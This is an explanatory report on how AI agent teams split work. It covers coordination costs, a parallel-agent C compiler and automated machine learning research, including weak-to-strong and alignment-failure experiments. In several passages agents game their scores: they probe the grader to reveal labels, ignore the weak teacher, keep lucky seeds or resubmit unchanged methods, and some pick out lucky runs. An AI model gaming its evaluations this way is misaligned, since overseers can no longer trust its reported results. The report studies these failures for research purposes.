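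A blueprint can still help with discovery. If an agent proves that a theorem follows from some unproved lemma, others know the lemma is worth proving and can make thousands of independent attempts at it, using Lean to check each one. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes Lean while looking for new results and seems to use the partial proofs to test its hypotheses.

The Fermat agents also had to find some arguments themselves. When one got stuck on a step in Mazur's argument, it found an algebraic argument instead. Many agents can make small discoveries like this at the same time if the overall plan is sound. The search for the plan is harder to split, since the key lemma may be one that nobody can state yet, like the long chain of theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

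For some recent results, writing the proof in Lean was the shorter part of the job. OpenAI's agents spent 17 hours on Lean for the Navier–Stokes proof, or 16% of the total time, so a perfect blueprint could have saved them at most that much.

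## What goes wrong when many agents share a task that has not been split?

Agents that share a task without a blueprint have to divide the work as they do it and can easily lose track of it, as in the failed first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Three costs of teamwork

Agents on a connected task repeat each other's work, spend effort on messages, and make changes that clash.

Agents running the same model are likely to repeat each other's work because they tend to notice the same things. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents improving the design of an optical device. Two of them independently began adjusting the same five measurements. One stopped when it saw the other's note describing its work, but without the note both would have finished the same search.

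Messages reduce repetition, but they take time. Suppose each worker has a 40-hour week, and every pair of workers spends an hour a week keeping each other informed. Twenty workers then get 420 hours of work done, a little over half of their total time. Forty workers get 40 hours done, the same as one person working alone. If everyone spends an hour a week with a separate coordinator instead of with each other, forty workers get 1,560 hours done, but the coordinator spends the whole week in meetings.

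The number of clashes also grows faster than the number of agents. If any two changes made at the same time have a 1% chance of clashing, ten changes produce about half a clash on average, and a hundred produce about 50. Combining changes less often makes this worse. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a data set of merge conflicts in code that AI agents submitted on GitHub, shows that conflict rates rise quickly with the size of the change.

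Parts can also fail to fit together even when no two agents edit the same file. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had a team of agents build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent built the core and left the nine standard libraries to subagents. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent had provided it. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of those tests needed that record.

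### Four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually of three agents plus any coordinator:

- **Independent.** The agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralized.** A coordinator hands out the work and combines the results.
- **Decentralized.** The agents debate with each other in rounds.
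- **Hybrid.** There is a coordinator, but the agents also exchange some messages directly.

One study tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and one of six sets of tasks. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so every message between its agents left less of that budget for the task itself.

The table shows changes relative to a single agent's success rate, which was 35% for financial analysis and 57% for a planning task in the game Minecraft.

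| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Planning | Turns per task | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | – | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | +57% | −70% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralized | +81% | −50% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralized | +75% | −42% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | +73% | −39% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The financial questions divide well because one agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third studies its operations. In the planning task, agents make an item from a stock of materials, and each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check the materials and a third craft the wall, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

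Kim and colleagues also estimate that 41% to 50% of the subtasks were done by more than one agent, though elsewhere they define the same figure as the similarity of the agents' outputs.

The error factor estimates, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It is highest for independent teams because nobody checks an agent's work before it goes into the final answer, whereas a coordinator can catch some mistakes. But the arrangements differed less in their failure rates than in their error factors. Across all six sets of tasks, independent teams failed 63% of the time, centralized teams 54% and single agents 53%. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor did not significantly predict success. It is also a poor guide to independent attempts with a good checker, which would discard most wrong answers instead of combining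 them with the right ones.

On average, teams did about as well as single agents. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This might partly explain the contrast between the two tasks in the table, since the single agent had more room to improve on the financial questions, but it can't easily explain why teams did so much worse at planning. The evidence for the threshold is also weaker than it looks, because there were only six sets of tasks. When the researchers accounted for similarities within each set, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105).

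### Do stronger models make better teams?

The nine models in the main experiment were GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, three Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and three Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5. All are now far behind the best models. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models, but only on web research. The best team scored 48% against a single agent's 45% with GPT-5.2, 50% against 36% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 48% against 34% with Gemini 3 Flash. They didn't repeat the planning task, where teams had the largest losses, so the newest model tested on it is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

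Lyu and colleagues tested three more recent models on a different kind of task. The models had to rebuild a program from its documentation, and they could run the original. Hidden tests measured how much of the rebuilt program worked. In the team version, the main agent could start subagents at any time.

On 16 hard programs, teams passed more tests than single agents, by 8.8 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The teams cost about three to four times as much. On 30 randomly chosen programs, the gains for the same three models were 1.2, 1.5 and 4.7 points, but one program accounts for more than half of the 4.7-point gain. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well as a team on the random programs.

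Some of the gain had little to do with teamwork. Single GPT-5.6 Sol agents tended to stop as soon as their own checks passed, even if many hidden tests would fail. Adding one sentence that told the agent to explore the original program thoroughly first raised its average score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. The median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few programs account for most of the increase. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping, and the sentence didn't help it. On these tasks, at least, a stronger model seems to need a team less.

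### Sixteen agents and one compiler

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code.

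The team had no coordinator, and the agents sent each other no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. Changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves.

This worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent took a different small program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

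Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. All sixteen ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so they were no more useful than one agent.

Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established compiler that already compiles Linux correctly. Each agent could now search for faults like this:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
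2. If the kernel works, the fault is not in the files that Claude's compiler handled, so try a different selection.
3. If the kernel fails, switch some of those files to GCC and test again, to narrow down where the fault is.

Suppose a kernel has 1,000 files, the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong, and each agent tests it on 50 files chosen at random. An agent's selection has a 64% chance of including at least one bad file, and repeatedly halving the selection isolates a bad file in about six more builds. Any other agent has only a 5% chance of having selected that same file, so the agents mostly find different faults.

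Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together. In the invented example, a random selection would include both files of a given pair about once in 400 tries. Carlini had to use another debugging technique to find the pairs that caused these faults.

The original test showed only that the kernel as a whole didn't work. The new one showed each agent where to look, which turned one shared task into many separate ones. A checker that locates errors can therefore make it possible to split a task even if nobody knows the parts in advance.

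This depended on several things that research projects often lack. A working compiler already existed. The kernel consisted of separate files, and the output of the two compilers could be combined. Most faults seem to have been confined to one file. If every fault had involved a hundred files, swapping a few at a time would have revealed much less. A research team doing something for the first time has no finished version to compare with, though an older version that still works can sometimes show which change broke a program.

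A person also had to come up with the new test. Carlini reports spending most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The agents couldn't always solve a problem once it was found. One piece of code that starts Linux on some processors has to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the best version from Claude's compiler took up more than 60, so the finished compiler leaves that piece to GCC.

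### How large should a team be?

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) varied team size on 200 program-rebuilding tasks like those Lyu and colleagues used. The lead agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its 2, 4, 8 or 16 workers ran on a cheaper model. In separate experiments, the workers helped only with planning, only with coding or only with testing.

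Adding planning workers kept raising the score. Two raised it by 3.2% over a single agent, and sixteen raised it by 7.1%. Adding workers that wrote or tested code stopped helping after the fourth, and teams of sixteen scored slightly lower than teams of four.

The likely reason is that "planning" here mostly meant running the original program with different inputs to find out what it does. This work is like a search, and workers can share it by each trying a different set of options. Extra programmers split the code into more files, which the lead then had to fit together. On a smaller set of tasks that came with an outline of the code, workers were most useful for writing the code. Each team size had only one run, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

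In a separate experiment with teams that chose their own size, Samway and colleagues let the agents message each other while they worked. Messaging made no clear difference to teams of stronger models, but teams of the weakest model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with it. Most of the messages were reports to the lead, who would have received each worker's results anyway.

A large team can also be harder to manage. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared teams of two, four and eight agents on one project. In the smaller teams, the manager avoided assigning closely connected parts of the code to different agents. With eight agents, the manager was less careful about this, and competing changes to the same part arrived at the same time.

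At Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, twenty agents at first shared a file that listed who was doing what, and only one could update it at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents spent most of their time waiting and got about as much done as two or three agents. Cursor then removed the wait, but with nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts.

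### Better tools for coordination

These failures may have had more to do with how the agents were organized than with how many there were. In Cursor's next system, planners created tasks and workers completed them without coordinating with other workers. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could work on the same code with few conflicts, and that they wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in about a week. But Lin doesn't compare this with a smaller team, so fifty agents might have done nearly as well.

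Mao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave agents a shared log of findings and a task list that showed what everyone was working on. Agents could post partial results for others to use right away, without going through a main agent. On one task, four Claude Opus 5.5 agents under a main agent spent 44% of their time waiting. With the shared log and task list, they spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times as fast.

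The table shows the average time per task on ten long tasks from each of two sets, with the new tools for the teams.

| Tasks | Model | One agent | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 26.9 min | 17.5 min | 13.2 min |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 130.8 min | 64.8 min | 52.5 min |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 16.6 min | 13.3 min | 12.4 min |
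| DeepSWE v1.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.6 min | 33.0 min | 31.6 min |

On Terminal-Bench, the researchers also found that removing any one of the early sharing of results, the information about what others were doing, or the shared log made two agents only about as fast as one.

Even with every tool in place, going from two agents to four cut the time by only 4% to 25% and raised the cost by 67% to 102%. Accuracy fell in three of the four cases, possibly because each agent had to assemble more of its solution from parts that others had written.

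Four agents were more useful on two larger jobs, rebuilding the programs ctags and pandoc within two hours. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent passed 34% of the ctags tests and 30% of the pandoc tests, two agents passed 41% and 38%, and four passed 53% and 50%. Pandoc converts between dozens of document formats and ctags indexes code in many programming languages, so the agents had plenty of separate features to work on.

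## What happened when many agents did machine learning research?

Many machine learning experiments are separate training runs that each end in a score, so agents should find them easier to divide among themselves than the parts of a compiler. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. When both had two hours in total per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts by making several short attempts and keeping the best. The experts gained more from extra time, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents.

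AI was soon improving real training systems too. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut the total training time by only 1%, because the calculation took up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in the design of a Google AI chip.

### Testing ideas in bulk

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that tests research ideas automatically. Language models propose each idea and write its code, and a scheduler runs the experiment on the next free machine. The system's two tasks were to train a small language model to a target quality in less time and to improve a standard reinforcement learning method for teaching a model mathematics.

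Like FunSearch, their evolutionary search builds new prompts from earlier results, but it works in rounds of 50 or 80 ideas that all run at once. Part of each new batch combines ideas that beat the starting program, while the rest explores different ones. Ten rounds produced these results:

| Task | Starting program | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train the language model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
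| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

The two human results took very different amounts of effort. The 2.1-minute record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that people had been working on since 2024. The 68.8% result is the best entry by a student in a Stanford course.

The models did better when they could read the results between rounds. Three rounds of 80 ideas from GPT-5 beat 240 ideas generated without feedback. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on. The other two models soon stopped, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best mathematics method within three rounds, largely by tuning hyperparameters.

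Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to propose better ideas, rewarding it for ideas that scored well. On the language-model task, each training step tested 128 ideas at once on 1,024 processors. The average idea improved, but the best one did not. The reward favored ideas that reliably worked a little, and versions of two simple changes grew from 51 of the 128 ideas at the start to 119 by the end.

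In early tests, some ideas gave the network access to the words it was supposed to predict, which made its score meaningless. The researchers prevented this by revealing one word at a time in the final test. They did not test whether the winning ideas also help larger models.

### Autoresearch on more machines

Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, runs one experiment at a time. An agent edits a training program, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. One overnight run completed 126 experiments, according to VentureBeat. Karpathy's first overnight run found about 20 improvements, which together took 11% off the time needed to match the older model GPT-2. Karpathy wanted the next version to "emulate a research community" instead of a single doctoral student, Fortune (2026) reported.

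SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many computers, gave one agent 16 processors instead of one. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours, usually in waves of 10 to 13. In one wave, it tested six network widths, then moved directly to the best one.

| Experiments | Main activity | Best score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.003 |
| 1–200 | Sweeping hyperparameters | 0.981 |
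| 200–420 | Making the network wider | 0.977 |
| 420–560 | Tuning the wider network | 0.975 |
| 560–700 | Tuning the optimizer | 0.974 |
| 700–910 | Trying combinations | Almost no change |

Three quarters of the improvement came from the first 200 experiments. Some of the later improvement may be due to hardware. The agent noticed that identical settings scored about 0.005 better on three of the 16 processors, which were faster and so fitted more training into five minutes. That difference is larger than the total gain after the 420th experiment.

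SkyPilot estimates that the agent got its result nine times as fast as it would have with one processor. But the one-processor run was simulated, and nine is just the ratio between the two runs' experiments per hour. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether an agent chooses better or worse experiments when it has to choose a dozen at a time.

Adding agents as well as processors has had mixed results on this task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat a single agent on three other tasks but did no better on autoresearch. *AutoScientists* (2026) had more success with a self-organized team. Starting from a program that the team had already improved, a single agent tried 100 experiments without finding anything better. The team found an improvement by changing the order of a normalization step, which the single agent never proposed. A team may be more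 useful once the obvious improvements have been found, if its members actually try different things.

### Chasing a human record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test for agents because they compete with years of human work. By April 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (METR, 2026). AI agents shared the credit for four of them. METR judged these four fairly shallow, though not very different from recent human contributions. Nobody had disclosed how many failed attempts the agents had made or how much computing they had used.

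In July, METR (2026) estimated how much money an agent can usefully spend on this problem. People needed very roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each 1% improvement. METR started six agents from a recent record and calculated, for each agent, the budget at which people would have made the same progress. These budgets ranged from $0 to about $3,000. As on RE-Bench, agents were better value than people only below that budget. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because these agents had only been picking out lucky runs.

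Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent can beat a person with a budget of $1,000. METR's explanation is that agents may be limited in the kinds of improvement they can find, so a second run has to search where the first has already found the easy gains.

Agents have done better on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and the better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

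Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models without internet access. The models started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then improved to 2,600. Claude Fable 5 came closest to the record, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days and closing 82% of the gap. Its best result after one day was 3,010 steps, or 41% of the gap, so half of its progress came after the first day.

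Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The stronger models ran their experiments better and revisited earlier results. Claude Opus 5 got a new best result by retesting a setting after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that helped together, although each change made the result worse alone. An agent starting from scratch can't revisit earlier results in this way until it has built up a similar program and set of results, so even this search requires some sustained work.

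### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic chose the AI safety problem of how people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model takes the place of the people. It labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and the agents look for ways to train a larger model on those labels. A score of 0 means the larger model does no better than the small model, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if all the labels had been correct.

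Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

Each of the nine agents had a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for looking inside the model or giving some examples more weight. When Wen and colleagues ran nine agents without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, made slower progress and finished with a lower score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts that score at almost three times the human one, so a little under 0.7. In preliminary tests, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether it was a fixed workflow, which prevented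 them from running a quick test before a full experiment, or a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.
- Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.
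- Some trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

Anthropic disqualified the hacks it found, but none of the researchers had predicted them. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Even without deliberate cheating, choosing methods by their test scores probably inflated the 0.97 somewhat.

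The best method also worked on other data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues may therefore never have tested the method that scored 0.97 at that scale.

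### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the score harder to game. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each behavior, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each one. A method that achieved 80% on one benchmark and 0% on another would score 0 rather than their average of 40%, so it couldn't score well by fitting a single benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and one additional benchmark was hidden from the agents.

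The top method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviors. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviors. Each researcher had up to eight hours but could not see results and revise the idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods per behavior, while the humans had about four ideas per behavior. At the study's rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model fees and a researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200, so a laboratory could afford the larger number of tries.

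Giving the agents different starting directions didn't improve their results this time. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't, and giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The agents often used very similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Variety may matter less when the published literature already points to a good approach, and all these agents had read the same survey of it. The agents also used a newer model than Wen and colleagues did.

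Sharing results seemed to help. On sycophancy, agents with a shared forum scored 23.3% and agents without one scored 17.1%. But each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which is tempting when only the best score counts. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but the reported results include no methods that cheated.

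Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best method brought the early version's score for good behavior to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This avoided having to transfer a method from a small model, but the score still covered only the same ten behaviors.

### What the tasks have in common

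In all these experiments, a program could score each attempt, one trial was short, and most of the models were tiny by current standards.

| Task | Length of one trial | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Faster language-model training (Si and colleagues) | 25 minutes on 8 processors | 124 million parameters |
| Autoresearch | 5 minutes on 1 processor | Small enough for 1 processor |
| Learning from a weak teacher | Less than 2 hours | 4 billion parameters |
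| Reducing bad behavior | About 30 minutes on 1 processor | 2 to 7 billion parameters |

Short trials let an agent learn from many results. In 48 hours, one agent can run up to 96 half-hour trials in a row. With automatic scoring, an agent also doesn't need to be good at judging ideas before trying them. The best model in the TASTE test was only slightly better than chance at this. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, so the agents' success is weak evidence about research without automatic scoring.

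Agents can also handle a somewhat broader job under these conditions. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents turned a raw model with 4 billion parameters into a general assistant in 104 hours, for about $12,000. Their assistant scored 67.3 on the tests the agents used during development, compared with 66.5 for the model developer's own version. On tests the agents didn't know about, the scores were 48.2 and 47.9.

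### More agents on the same problem

None of these experiments shows how progress depends on the number of agents. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT training more efficient, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The period must be fixed because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on, which could be mistaken for diminishing returns to extra agents. Trammell also suggests measuring how many more agents can work usefully when they have better coordination tools.

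As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a curve for machine learning research. There are results from related tests:

- In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents each controlled a robot and shared what they learned about training it. Larger groups found a successful method sooner.
- In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialized roles wrote code for graphics processors that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than code from agents exploring independently.
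- Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in teams of up to nine. Across 12 general benchmarks, these teams scored about as well as the best of eight independent attempts, in an estimated half of the time.

The closest thing to the proposed curve comes from software development, where *Agensh* (2026) had different numbers of agents rebuild the document converter pandoc in six hours. A single agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9%, and 1,024 agents reached 55.1%. Each doubling up to 128 agents added 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling after that added 1.4. Eight agents passed 30% of the tests by the 90-minute check and 128 agents by the 30-minute check, so 16 times as many agents got there about three times as fast. Extra agents may help less on NanoGPT, because changes to one training program affect each other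 more than pandoc's separate features do.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If agents never communicate and one group makes ten times as many attempts as another, the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger group, so a tenfold increase in independent attempts is always worth 400 points. On four benchmarks, agents that kept working on one attempt eventually gained no more than 400 points from each tenfold increase in computing. At that point, it is reasonable to start new attempts in parallel. But the rating measures how often the larger group wins, not by how much, so the actual improvement could still become tiny.

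Trammell's test would not be very expensive on a small model. At SkyPilot's prices, a processor costs about $2 an hour and an agent's session about $9. Running groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents for eight hours, with one processor per agent, would cost about $28,000 in total. Scores on these tasks are noisy, so the test would need several repeats, each at the same price.

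## How do the activities of machine learning research divide?

The agents in those experiments mostly did one kind of machine learning research, in which each short trial produces a score. A laboratory that develops large models also has to decide which trials to run, interpret the results, and eventually commit weeks of computing to one design.

Researchers can make training cheaper by writing faster kernels, the small programs that each perform one calculation on a graphics processor. In an ablation, they remove one part of a method to see how much the result depends on it. In a scaling study, they train several sizes of the same design to predict how well a much larger one would do.

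In the last column of the table, "measured" means somebody has varied the number of attempts, workers or chips and recorded the result. "Judgment" means the verdict is an inference from the other columns.

| Activity | Checker | Length of one try | Waits for | Suits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning hyperparameters | Score on test data | Minutes to days | Working training code | Independent attempts, in a few rounds | Measured |
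| Optimizing kernels | Speed, and a comparison with correct output | Minutes | A slower version that works | Attempts in rounds, with shared results | Measured |
| Ablations | Change in score | One small training run | A finished method | Decomposition | Judgment |
| Debugging | Tests | Minutes to days | A failure that somebody has noticed | Decomposition if tests locate the faults, otherwise sustained work | One compiler project |
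| Filtering data | Score of a model trained on the result | Hours to days | A small model to test with | Decomposition to apply a filter, independent attempts to choose one | Judgment |
| Proposing ideas | Expert opinion, then an experiment | Minutes, plus the experiment | Earlier results | Independent attempts, with falling returns | Measured |
| Scaling studies | Accuracy of the forecast for a larger model | Days to weeks | A settled design | Decomposition | Judgment |
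| Main training run | Score during and after training | Weeks to months | Small-scale results, data and chips | Sustained work, with many chips sharing each step | Measured |
| Interpreting results and choosing directions | Expert opinion, then months of later results | Hours to decide, months to find out | Finished experiments | Sustained work | Judgment |
| Building theory | Proof checking, but only opinion on whether the theory is useful | Days to years | Earlier definitions and failures | Sustained work, until someone can write a blueprint | Judgment |

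Several of these verdicts depend on how thorough the work has to be. A method with ten parts needs ten ablations, which can all run at once. But removing parts one at a time can miss interactions between them, like the pairs of changes in the NanoGPT contest that hurt separately but helped together. Testing every pair takes another 45 runs, and testing every combination takes 1,024 runs in total.

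How similar the attempts are depends more on what generates them than on the activity. A thousand copies of one model may all propose the same ablation, while a random search does not keep returning to the same setting.

### Why chips can't finish a training run in an hour

A language model learns in steps. At each step, the chips take a batch of text and calculate how to change the model's weights so that it predicts that text slightly better. The next step starts from the changed weights, so it can't begin until the previous one finishes.

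Extra chips can share a training step by each processing part of a larger batch. A larger batch gives a more reliable direction for changing the model, which allows bigger changes and fewer steps. But once the direction is reliable enough, adding more text hardly improves it. In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed that there is a critical batch size. As *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) restates the idea, a model learns about as much from each token as the batch grows to that size, then less per token as it grows further.

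For a worked example, suppose the critical batch size is 10 million tokens, each chip handles 10,000 tokens per step, and a step takes two seconds. A common approximation for the number of steps needed to reach a given quality is

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

With a minimum of 50,000 steps, this gives:

| Chips | Tokens per step | Steps | Days | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
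| 100 | 1 million | 550,000 | 12.7 | 0.55 trillion |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 100,000 | 2.3 | 1 trillion |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 55,000 | 1.3 | 5.5 trillion |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 50,500 | 1.2 | 50.5 trillion |

The first tenfold increase in chips makes the run 5.5 times as fast, the second 1.8 times and the third only 1.09 times. The last run finishes a little over a day sooner than the run with 1,000 chips but uses about 50 times as much text. The formula has the same form as the one for parallel attempts with a minimum time, which here is 50,000 steps of two seconds each, or about 28 hours.

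Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a critical batch size of about 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens.

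For a trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 10 million tokens, so training takes about 100,000 steps. For ten trillion, it gives about 30 million tokens, or 340,000 steps. Training on ten times as much text therefore takes about 3.4 times as many steps, even if the developer buys enough chips to train at the critical batch size. These figures are extrapolations, since the paper used the formula only for runs of up to 152 billion tokens.

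Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size at different points in training. They took saved copies of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, continued training each copy on 2 billion tokens with various batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably harm the model's predictions. For both models, this size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and leveled off at around 17 million tokens. The formula gives about 8 million tokens for a run as long as theirs, though it describes a whole run and they measured single points within one. An older method, based on how much the calculated parameter changes vary between examples, produced estimates several orders of magnitude too low.

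The critical batch size grew during training in these measurements, so Merrill and colleagues tried to shorten training by starting with a small batch and enlarging it. They doubled the batch size twice during a run of the smaller model. The run needed 43% fewer steps than the original and ended up slightly better. If each step took the same time, it would finish 1.75 times as fast. The better method reduced the depth of the job, but tens of thousands of steps still had to happen in order.

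### Small runs before large ones

Laboratories usually test a new idea on smaller models before trying it in their largest one. Suppose an idea has to pass a one-day test on a small model and a one-week test on a medium one before it goes into a main run of two months. The sequence takes about 69 days, whether the laboratory starts with one idea or ten thousand. As in successive halving, a later stage can't begin until an idea has passed the earlier ones.

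Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They said that large experiments lose little time to bugs because researchers usually run smaller versions first. The time it took to write the code was mostly what limited the small experiments. If coding became much faster, laboratories could test many more ideas at small scale.

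Coding has become much faster since then. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

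A pilot experiment at METR gives a more direct measurement on one task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A better assistant shortens each piece of the researcher's work, including steps that must happen in order, but it shortens a week-long training run only if someone uses it to make the training faster, as these participants did.

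Results from small models can also be misleading about larger ones. One interviewed researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on the early models could have dropped it. A method can also do well in small tests and then fail to help a larger model. For example, one of the Anthropic agents' methods for learning from a weak teacher gave no clear gain on a production model. Running more experiments doesn't correct either mistake if all of them use models that are too small.

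### Experiments that compete for computers

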